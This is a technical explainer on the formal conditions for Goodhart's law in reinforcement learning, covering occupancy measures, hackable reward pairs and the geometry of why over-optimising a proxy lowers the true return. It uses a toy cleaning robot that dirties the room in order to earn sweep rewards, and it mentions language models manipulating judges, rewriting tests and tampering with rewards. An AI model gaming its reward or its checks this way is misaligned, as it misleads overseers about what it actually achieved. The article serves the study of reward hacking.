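# Formal conditions under which Goodhart's law holds in reinforcement learning

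## What does it mean to say that over-optimising a proxy reward is likely to do harm?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a program that steers a robot, plays a game or writes text) learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent does. A designer writes this rule or trains a model to supply it, but it rarely captures everything the designer wants. The reward function the agent trains on is therefore called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which would express what the designer wants. During training, an agent may improve on both at first, then keep improving on the proxy while getting worse on the true reward. This is called Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Researchers have proved theorems about it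 and measured it in experiments, but they define "harm" differently, and their definitions of "likely" vary even more.

### A robot that tips out its own bin

The theory usually uses a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

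Suppose a cleaning robot looks after one room. The room is either dirty or clean, and it starts dirty. When the room is dirty, the robot can sweep, which makes it clean, or idle. When the room is clean, the robot can idle or empty its bin onto the floor, which makes the room dirty again. The designer wants a clean room, so the true reward is 1 for every step that begins with the room clean and 0 for every other step. But sweeps are easier to count than cleanliness is to measure, so the designer uses a proxy reward that gives 1 point for each sweep and 0.4 for each step in which the robot idles in a clean room. The discount factor is 0.9.

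A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is defined by p, the probability that the robot sweeps a dirty floor, and q, the probability that it tips out the bin in a clean room. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by 0.9^t. A robot that always sweeps and never tips out the bin has a clean room from the second step onwards, so its true return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, the highest any policy can achieve.

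One more object carries most of the theory. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for each state and action, how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted as before:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state at step t is s and the action is a)

A robot that chooses between its two actions by coin toss has an occupancy of 2.75 for sweeping a dirty floor, 2.75 for idling on it, 2.25 for idling in a clean room and 2.25 for tipping. Its return is the sum of these occupancies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The true return is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 and the proxy return is 2.75 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 3.65. Every reward function is a different set of weights on the same occupancy measure, which makes it easy to compare two rewards on one policy.

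### From the Bank of England to the rise and fall of a curve

Goodhart's own observation was about a monetary regularity he had helped to find. In the late 1960s the Bank of England, where he worked as an economist, asked him whether incomes and interest rates predict how much money people hold. His 1970 estimates suggested a fairly stable relationship, which, if it held, would let the Bank control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank used his work as one argument for ending the direct credit controls that had bound the main banks more or less continuously since 1939. The new system began in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

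His function broke down within a couple of years, as bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, puts much of this down to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering much more attractive rates. He also noticed that, across developed countries, the measure of money that performed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made this a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies as the first reference to the law.

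*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known slogan, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, according to the *Goodhart's Law* entry in FORRT's glossary of open research.

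Both sentences describe a relationship that stops holding. Neither implies that the thing people cared about gets worse, since a broken correlation could leave the true return flat. The reinforcement-learning version is stronger. According to Karwowski and colleagues, optimising the proxy should at first improve performance on the true objective, but once the correlation between the two breaks down, further optimisation should make performance worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

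The curve's horizontal axis is optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has pushed the policy towards the maximum of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues measure this in two ways. One starts by computing, for each action, the best proxy return still obtainable after taking it. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(return/α). A very large α makes the choice almost uniformly random, and an α close to zero gives the proxy's optimal policy. They define the pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 to 1. The robot behaves as follows.

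| Pressure λ | Chance of sweeping a dirty floor | Chance of tipping out the bin | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.65 | 4.50 |
| 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 4.11 | 5.00 |
| 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 4.99 | 5.71 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 5.19 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 4.74 |

As optimisation pressure increases, the proxy return keeps rising, while the true return peaks near λ = 0.84 and then falls. On a dirty floor, sweeping yields 0.53 points more proxy return than idling, so the robot learns to sweep even under mild pressure, which increases both returns. Tipping out the bin yields only 0.07 points more than leaving the room alone, so the robot starts doing it only under stronger pressure. At full pressure, it alternates between sweeping and tipping out the bin forever. Over the last 0.27-point rise in proxy return, the true return falls by almost one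 point.

### Harm compared with what?

The robot ends at 4.74, well below its peak of 5.71 but still a little above its starting value of 4.50. The training has therefore done harm compared with stopping earlier, but not compared with no training at all.

The drop height is the distance from the peak to the end, here 0.98. Karwowski and colleagues normalise it so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1, which makes the robot's drop about 0.11. (Their printed formula subtracts the peak from the end and gives a negative number, but the positive one is easier to discuss.) Training can have a large drop height and still produce a policy much better than the one it started from.

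The other comparison is with the base policy, from which optimisation starts. Suppose the designer also minds the dust that the robot raises, so the true reward loses half a point each time the robot tips out the bin. With the proxy unchanged, the true return now starts at 3.38, climbs to about 4.04 and ends at 2.37, so the designer would have done better to keep the base policy. If the penalty were 2 points, the true return would fall from the start. This would be harmful, but it wouldn't be Goodharting, because the true return never rises.

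The two comparisons call for different decisions. If the true return ends below its peak but above its starting value, training was worth doing, and the designer has to decide when to stop, which is hard because they usually can't observe the true return. If it ends below its starting value, the designer has to decide whether to optimise this proxy so hard at all. Published definitions do not always specify the comparison. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe reward hacking as optimisation that shifts a model towards outputs that maximise the proxy "while degrading" the true reward, but they don't say whether the degradation is relative to the starting model or the best model reached during training.

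### Possible, frequent or certain

The weakest claim is that the two reward functions form a hackable pair, meaning that for some policies A and B, the proxy ranks A above B and the true reward ranks B above A. If the true return peaks and then falls during optimisation, the pair must be hackable, because the final policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the peak. But a hackable pair need not produce a fall, as the robot example shows. If the payment for leaving a clean room alone rises from 0.4 to 0.5, idling in a clean room narrowly beats tipping out the bin. The proxy's optimal policy is then truly optimal, and the true return keeps rising as optimisation pressure increases. Yet the two rewards still rank some policies differently. A robot that alternates between sweeping and tipping has a proxy return of 5.26 and a true return of 4.74, while a lazier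 robot that sweeps a dirty floor 60% of the time and never tips has a proxy return of 5.16 and a true return of 8.44. The proxy ranks these two in the wrong order, but this does no harm because optimisation ends at neither. So when Karwowski and colleagues cite the theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, the result concerns what is possible, not what is likely.

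A claim that Goodharting occurs "with high probability" has no meaning without a specified distribution of environments and reward pairs. In the robot's room, Goodharting occurs whenever the payment for leaving a clean room alone is below 0.474. If designers choose the payment uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of Goodharting is 47%. If they choose between 0 and 0.4, it is certain, and if they choose between 0.5 and 1, it never happens. Karwowski and colleagues write in their introduction that Goodharting occurs "with high probability" for a wide range of environments and rewards, but their own count, over environments and reward pairs that they generated at random, is 19.3%. Such a figure applies to real projects only as far as real designers make mistakes like those in the sample.

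Other claims concern what happens in the limit. For any payment below 0.474, the robot's true return is certain to be past its peak as λ approaches 1. This claim is the strongest in its certainty, but it doesn't specify how much optimisation pressure the fall requires. With a payment of 0.47, the true return peaks at about 6.16 and falls by 1.42 in the limit, but at λ = 0.99 it has fallen by only 0.29. Real training stops short of the limit, so a theorem about the limit can be true and have little bearing on training in practice.

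*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a different kind of limit, without an MDP. It models the measure as the goal plus a random error and looks at the cases with the highest measured values. If the error is normally distributed, the Goodhart effect is very weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, then among the top cases, higher measured values go with lower goal values. The certainty of this result depends on an assumption about tails that nobody can check from ordinary cases.

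### Correlated over what?

The correlation between a proxy and what designers want depends on which cases are considered, and training changes those cases. Designers often defend a proxy by citing this correlation, but it may not hold after training.

The robot has four deterministic policies, since it can either sweep or idle on a dirty floor and either tip or idle in a clean room. Across these four, proxy return and true return have a correlation of 0.87, so most people would call the proxy good. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between policies that sweep and policies that never do. Among policies that always sweep a dirty floor and differ only in their probability of tipping, the correlation is exactly −1, so every gain in proxy return comes with a loss in true return. Optimisation moves the robot from the wider set of policies into this narrower one because the robot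 first learns to sweep.

The correlation also depends on whether it is computed over returns or single rewards. For single steps, weighted by how often the coin-tossing robot does each thing, the two rewards have a correlation of about −0.35, because the proxy reward is highest for sweeping and a sweep always begins with a dirty room. The benefit arrives a step later, so it appears only in the returns. A designer who tested this proxy on individual steps would therefore reject it, even though it might look good when tested on whole policies.

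Goodhart's money-demand function had the same weakness. He estimated it from the behaviour of banks under credit controls, and once the controls were gone, the banks behaved in ways that his data could not have included.

### Four routes to the same failure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects by mechanism. In the regressional variant, choosing the cases with the highest proxy also favours those whose errors inflate it, so the goal is achieved less well than the proxy indicates. In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, intervening breaks the link between them, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

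Only some of these variants produce a falling curve. If the goal and the error are both normal, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected goal is half the measured value. The goal therefore tends to fall short of a high measured value, but the expected goal still rises whenever the measure does, so regressional Goodhart with normal errors never makes further selection harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this variant the easiest to beat because a statistician can simply correct for it. It compares going from regressional to extremal Goodhart with going from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

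The formal results mostly model regressional and extremal Goodhart. Theorems about the distribution of errors extend the regressional case to errors with heavy tails. Theorems about Markov decision processes (MDPs) fit the extremal variant best, because both reward functions stay fixed while optimisation pushes the policy to an extreme where they diverge. Causal Goodhart is not a separate case in an MDP, because every policy is an intervention and the transition function already includes its effects. It may also be hard to distinguish in experiments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against learned rewards, expects it to look the same as regressional Goodhart.

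The cleaning robot's mechanism places it among the adversarial cases. It makes dirt in order to sweep it up, just as people in a possibly apocryphal story told by Manheim and Garrabrant bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones. An MDP can still model the robot because the room, the two actions and the scoring rule never change. The theorems don't cover an agent that interferes with the scoring itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because its models were too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might break down once models became capable of them. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were listing manipulating the judge, rewriting tests and tampering with the reward among the recognised forms of reward hacking.

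## Is any imperfect reward function safe to optimise?

Designers who can't write down the true reward might settle for a proxy that misses some distinctions between policies but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when such a proxy exists. They looked at whether any change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. They assumed nothing about the path training takes between policies, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often ends at policies that are far from optimal.

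### Hackable, equivalent and trivial pairs

The definition requires an environment, meaning an MDP without its reward function, and a set of policies to compare. A pair of reward functions is hackable if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie doesn't count as an opposite ranking, so a pair can be unhackable even if one policy beats another under the first reward and ties with it under the second.

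A pair of rewards can be unhackable for the uninteresting reason that the two are equivalent or one is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent on a policy set if they rank its policies in the same order, as they do when one is double the other. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same return under it. A trivial reward never ranks two policies in the opposite order from another reward, but an agent can't learn anything from it either. A useful coarse proxy would have to be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

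Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen are each worth 1 point of true reward, and the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. This pair is unhackable, because the kitchen's 1 point of true reward can never outweigh a difference of a whole room elsewhere. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but less true reward. A proxy can also ignore small differences in value and remain unhackable. For example, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward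 than cleaning the kitchen alone but only 2.5 points of true reward.

These results hold only if the robot does not choose its actions at random. If it can, even the proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is unsafe to optimise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets 0.5 under both, so switching to this behaviour raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

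### Why the returns must disagree somewhere

According to the paper's main theorem, if a policy set contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it. An open set of policies contains, along with each of its policies, every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all policies contains one. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions and no unreachable states, but nothing else about how the environment works. (The paper's abstract overstates the result. It says that one of the two rewards must be constant, which leaves out equivalent pairs.)

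The proof is short if policies may have memory. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. An agent can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. Under each reward, any other policy earns the same as this strategy does for some probability of heads. Suppose that probability were 30% under the first reward and 50% under the second. Then using a coin with a 40% chance of heads would earn more than the policy under the first reward and less under the second, which would make the pair hackable. The two probabilities must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

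Ordinary policies depend only on the current state, so they can't depend on an earlier coin toss. The proof for these policies uses geometry. A small example has one state, one decision and three actions, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0. A policy here is three probabilities that add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three actions. These probabilities are also the policy's occupancy measure.

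1. A policy's return is its occupancy measure weighted by the rewards, so it is linear. The same step in the same direction changes the return by the same amount wherever the step starts.
2. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move its occupancy measure in every direction available in the environment. An open set of policies therefore fills a solid region of occupancy measures. In the example the region is a patch of the triangle.
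3. Within that region, each return has a direction in which it rises fastest. Call these directions u and v, give each a length of 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Now take a small step in the direction u − v. The first return changes in proportion to u · (u − v) = 1 − cos θ, and the second in proportion to v · (u − v) = cos θ − 1. Unless θ is zero, the first return rises and the second falls, so the policies at the two ends of the step make the pair hackable.
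4. If θ is zero, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. By linearity this holds for every policy, so the two rewards rank them all identically.

In the example, θ is about 19 degrees, so the true and proxy rewards are close but still hackable. Under the true reward, always taking action 2 earns 0.5, while taking action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 3 otherwise earns 0.4. Under the proxy, action 2 earns 0.2 and the mix still earns 0.4, so the ranking reverses. The same happens for any mix of actions 1 and 3 that takes action 1 with probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

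The result depends on linearity. Skalse's later Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a contrasting example from outside reinforcement learning. The function tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is flat for negative numbers and rises for positive ones. ReLU treats all negative numbers as equal but never reverses tanh's ordering, so it would be a safe, coarse proxy for tanh. A return is linear, so it has the same slope everywhere and can't be flat in one region and rise in another.

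### Smaller sets of policies

The theorem also applies to the set of policies whose return is within some small margin of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. The Alignment Forum summary also includes the set of policies close to a given base policy. Disagreements can therefore matter even if training never visits most policies. A common safeguard is to stop training from moving the policy far from where it started, but however small the permitted region, the step in direction u − v fits inside it. The restriction does limit the damage. Because returns are linear, halving the width of a region of occupancy measures halves the largest possible disagreement within it.

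Finite sets of policies are different. The most important example is the set of deterministic policies, which is finite whenever the states and actions are. In the earlier example of the robot with the bin, when the proxy gives a reward of 0.5 for leaving a clean room alone, the two reward functions rank all four deterministic policies identically but rank some random policies differently.

Skalse and colleagues argue that a finite set of policies always allows a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually turn the true reward into its negative. This eventually reverses every ranking, so at some point a pair of policies must tie for the first time. The reward at that point ties at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it hasn't reversed any rankings. The argument fails only if all the policies tie at once, which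 would make the proxy trivial.

The paper claimed that it is always possible to avoid this if at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is too weak. The occupancy measures must also not all lie on one line. If they do, a policy's rank depends only on its position along the line and on whether the return rises or falls in that direction. A second reward can then only rank the policies in the same order, rank them in reverse or give them all the same return. The simplest counterexample is a set of two policies, since any two points lie on a line. With three policies that form a triangle, the gradual turn can make two of them tie while the third has a different return, and the original proof works. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor, which seems right, since few interesting policy sets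 lie on a line.

More seriously, according to the Alignment Forum summary, the finite result works only because a small change to a reward can leave the reward almost the same on a finite set, so the result is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The guarantee also doesn't apply to random policies, which training methods pass through when they adjust action probabilities gradually.

### Proxies that only lose detail

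Skalse and colleagues also study a special kind of unhackable proxy called a simplification. A simplification turns at least one strict preference into a tie, keeps all existing ties, and never reverses a preference. In the three-room example, giving 1 point per room is a simplification when the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom when all three rooms are worth 1 is unhackable but not a simplification, because the attic and kitchen tie under the true reward but not under the proxy.

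Even on a finite set, a designer can't choose freely which distinctions to drop. The paper examines an environment with two states, 0 and 1, in which each action moves the agent to the state of its choice. Both starting states are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are to go to 0 every time, go to 1 every time, stay put or switch every time. Their occupancy measures imply that, for every reward function,

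J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch)

where J is the return. Suppose the true reward ranks them, from worst to best, as go to 0, stay, go to 1, switch. A proxy can treat the bottom two as equal. But if it treats the middle two as equal, the equation puts "go to 0" halfway between them and "switch", so the worst policy is no longer the worst. Of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, only 12 come from any reward function at all.

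A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the number of independent directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ is at least two more than the number of independent directions in which the true reward already has ties. The paper's printed rule counts independent occupancy measures instead of differences between them, which gives one direction too many and contradicts its two-state example. In that example the policies differ in two directions, so a reward without ties has a simplification. After one tie is created, only one direction remains, and any further tie makes all four policies equal.

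### When the reward is right but the model of the world is wrong

Many agents plan with a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to world models, where the reward is correct but the model's transition function is wrong. The world model and the real environment are exploitable if some policy A earns more reward than some policy B in one and less in the other.

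The geometric proof above doesn't apply here, because a return isn't linear in the transition probabilities. An error in the first step changes which states the agent reaches, and so which errors it meets later. The paper instead uses the fact that a return is always a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At any policy where the returns under the world model and under reality rise fastest in different directions, a small step can raise one and lower the other. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, they must agree everywhere because the returns are ratios of polynomials, and the model and reality then rank all policies identically. So every non-trivial world model that isn't equivalent to reality is exploitable on any policy set containing an open set. The 2022 theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

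The result for finite sets does not extend to world models. The paper's counterexample has three policies. Whatever the transitions, one earns 1 point at every step, one earns 0, and the third earns something in between. Every world model therefore ranks them in the same order, so there is no non-equivalent model that could be unexploitable. This failure is harmless, but it rules out a general guarantee, and the paper leaves open whether any simple condition could provide one.

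Its positive result comes from ignoring small reversals. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next state, over all states and actions. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will accept, where a reversal counts as larger than ε only if both the model and reality separate the two policies by more than ε. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon is at most

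H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The proof starts from a known limit on how far a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in reality. A reversal larger than ε requires this difference to exceed ε for at least one of the two policies.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and the highest possible return is 10. If a designer accepts reversals of up to 1 point, a tenth of that return, the model can misplace at most about 1.2% of the probability at any step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the highest return is 100, so keeping reversals within a tenth of the highest return lowers that limit to about 0.11%. The paper also gives a rougher rule that horizons shorter than √(ε/δ) are safe.

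No better guarantee is possible from ε and δ alone, because some pairs of models reach the limit exactly. Many other pairs fall far short of it. In one of the paper's examples, with a 10-step horizon, the two models differ by as much as 81% of the probability, yet the largest reversal is 0.66 points, compared with a bound of about 8.8. In another, the models differ less, by at most 64%, but the largest reversal is 4.35 points, compared with a bound of about 8.5.

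A similar but simpler argument applies when the reward is wrong. If the proxy reward is within d of the true reward for every state and action, no reversal can exceed d times the effective horizon. This bound is reassuring only when the proxy is accurate everywhere, which designers can seldom check.

### A hackable pair that does no harm

In the three-action example, the two rewards are hackable, but action 1 is best under both. Suppose training starts from the policy that takes each action a third of the time, and always changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Training first moves probability to action 1 from the other two, mostly from action 3. When the probability of action 3 reaches zero, the policy takes action 1 five times out of six, and the true return has risen from 0.5 to about 0.92. Training then moves the remaining probability from action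 2 to action 1, and the true return reaches its maximum of 1. The true return never falls during training, whatever the starting policy.

Action 2 and the 40/60 mix do form a reversal, but this kind of training never switches from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" because it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return even when training would be very unlikely to find them. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight each reversal by the probability that training encounters it, or ignore reversals below some size.

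Their practical advice goes further than this. They argue that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", and that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values. The theorem does imply that a learned reward is hackable, unless it happens to be equivalent to the true one. But it doesn't follow that optimising a hackable reward is unsafe, because optimising the proxy in the three-action example is safe. They also write elsewhere in the paper that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

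*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, calls requiring unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true return. It also points out that the proxy should be reasonable. If a designer optimises the exact negative of the true reward, the true return falls, but few people would call that hacking. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if the proxy's optimal policy has a lower true return than the base policy. With the uniform policy as the base, the three-action proxy is not hackable by this standard, since optimising it doubles the true return.

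Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable under the 2022 definition, including both this harmless one and the one that led the robot to tip out its bin. We therefore can't use hackability to judge how often optimisation does harm.

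## How does raising the proxy come to lower the true return?

Whether a hackable pair does harm depends on the sequence of policies that training produces. Karwowski and colleagues trace this sequence through the space of occupancy measures and use simple geometry to explain why the true return can rise and then fall.

### The space of possible behaviour

Not every list of numbers can be an occupancy measure. No number in the list can be negative. The discounted time that an agent spends in a state must also balance, so it equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from wherever the agent was one step earlier. For every state s′,

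Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ τ(s′ | s, a) · η(s, a)

where μ gives the starting probabilities and τ the transition probabilities.

These conditions are all linear, so the lists that meet them form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, and any other policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of these corners. With |S| states and |A| actions, each list has |S||A| entries. Each state's balance equation removes one dimension, so the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

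The cleaning robot has two states and two actions, so its polytope is a flat figure, in this case a triangle. At one corner the robot never sweeps. At another it sweeps once and then leaves the clean room alone, and at the last it alternates between sweeping and tipping out its bin. (There are four deterministic policies, but the two that never sweep share a corner, because the room never becomes clean and the robot's plans for a clean room make no difference.)

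On each face of the polytope, one of the numbers in the list is zero, so an agent that reaches a face has completely stopped taking a particular action in a particular state.

### Measuring the angle between two rewards

Because returns are linear, each return has one direction of steepest increase across the whole polytope. The angle between these directions for two rewards is a natural measure of how much the rewards disagree.

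The angle has to be measured inside the polytope's own space. The robot's true and proxy rewards are four-dimensional vectors 75 degrees apart. But part of each vector points out of the plane that contains the triangle, and no policy lies outside that plane. Removing those parts gives the projected angle, written θ below, which is only 43 degrees.

The discarded part of the reward is what potential shaping can produce. In potential shaping, a designer picks a number φ(s) for each state, subtracts φ(s) from the reward whenever the agent acts in s, and adds γφ(s′) when it arrives in the next state s′. Each addition cancels against the subtraction one step later, leaving only the subtraction for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. Potential shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect the ranking. Karwowski and colleagues note that the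 expected rewards it produces are exactly the vectors perpendicular to the polytope. If A is the matrix of the balance equations, the projection that removes these vectors is M = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

Two rewards are equivalent if the projected angle between them is zero. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions and finds that every distance in it matches this angle up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that projecting onto the polytope's directions is a valid way to remove the parts of a reward that can't affect the ranking of policies.

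When an agent makes a single decision, the projection subtracts the average reward from each action's reward. The cosine of the angle between the projected proxy and true rewards is then the ordinary correlation between the two rewards across the actions.

### A path that turns

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly this path, because steepest ascent resembles common gradient methods.

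Suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The proxy correctly ranks action 3 last but ranks the other two in the wrong order. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.83, and the angle between them is about 34 degrees. Training starts from the uniform policy, which has a true return of 0.533.

Action 1's proxy reward is 0.4 above the average of 0.6, action 2's is 0.2 above it and action 3's is 0.6 below it. Steepest ascent changes the three probabilities in proportion to these differences, so action 3 loses probability to the other two until the agent takes action 1 with probability 5/9, action 2 with probability 4/9 and action 3 never. By then the true return has risen to 0.778.

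At this point the path meets a face of the polytope. The probability of action 3 can't go below zero, so the only way to raise the proxy is to move probability from action 2 to action 1. Each unit moved raises the proxy return by 0.2 and lowers the true return by 0.4. The path follows the face to its end, where the agent always takes action 1 and the true return is 0.6.

The proxy and the path stay the same in the table below, and only the true reward changes.

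| True rewards of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Angle to the proxy | True return at the start | At the turn | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1, 0 | 34° | 0.533 | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| 0.3, 1, 0 | 54° | 0.433 | 0.611 | 0.300 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 38° | 0.400 | 0.644 | 1.000 |

When the true reward for action 1 is 0.3, the correlation with the proxy is still 0.59 and the true return rises at first, but the policy ends up worse than the uniform one. The angle widens as the true reward for action 1 falls from 1 towards 0. Below about 11 degrees, the true return never falls. Between 11 and 41 degrees, it falls from its peak but ends above its starting value, and beyond 41 degrees it ends below that value.

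In the general case, if the projected angle θ is below 90 degrees and the starting policy gives every action some probability, the path first runs straight up the proxy's slope, and the true return rises by cos θ per unit of distance (with the true reward scaled to length 1). When the path meets a face, it turns to follow the proxy's projection onto that face, and the true return may then keep rising or start to fall. Training first removes actions that look bad under the proxy, and if the proxy is reasonable, many of these are also bad under the true reward. The remaining choices can be ones that the two rewards rank differently.

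### When a turn can do harm

Let α be the angle between the direction of travel and the projected proxy. The true return falls only if the angle between the direction of travel and the true reward is more than 90°. That angle is at most θ + α, because the true reward is θ away from the proxy. So the true return can fall only if θ + α > 90°.

Karwowski and colleagues state this condition in terms of the face's normal, the direction that points straight out of the face. The path along a face follows the proxy's projection onto that face, so the angle between the proxy and the normal is 90° − α. The true return can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the normal. In the three-action example, the proxy is 11 degrees from the normal, so the true return cannot fall if the true reward is within 11 degrees of the proxy.

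The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the angle measures the size of the proxy's error but not its direction. The true reward in the table's last row is 38 degrees from the proxy, further than the one in the first row, yet fully optimising the proxy maximises the true return. The proxy understates how much better action 1 is, but optimisation still leads to action 1.

Small changes to a proxy can also have sudden effects. Suppose a designer starts with the true reward 0.6, 1, 0 and shifts it gradually towards the proxy 1, 0.8, 0. For the first two-thirds of the way, action 2 stays on top and training ends with a true return of 1. Just beyond that point, 23 degrees from the true reward, action 1 overtakes action 2. The path then turns the other way along the face, and the true return peaks at 0.8 before ending at 0.6. The closest proxies that cause a fall thus have a slightly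 larger drop height than the original one. (They are also the slowest to do their damage, because near the switch the proxy hardly distinguishes the two actions.)

Karwowski and colleagues show the same switch in an environment with two states and two actions. They train on two proxies and find a fall only with the one further from the true reward, for which the path turns towards a different corner. (Their text gives the two angles in the wrong order. In their reward tables one proxy is the average of the true reward and the other proxy, so it has to be the closer one, and it is the one that causes no fall.)

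### Why later turns are more dangerous

In most environments the path turns many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove (Proposition 3) that the proxy return rises no faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it. If a later segment raised the proxy faster than the one before it, a straight line from the start of the earlier segment to the end of the later one would also raise the proxy faster than the earlier segment did. A convex polytope contains every straight line between two of its points, so steepest ascent would have taken this line instead.

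As the proxy's gains slow, the direction of travel turns further from the proxy, so the angle between them, α, never decreases. The true return can fall only if θ exceeds 90° − α, so this threshold never increases.

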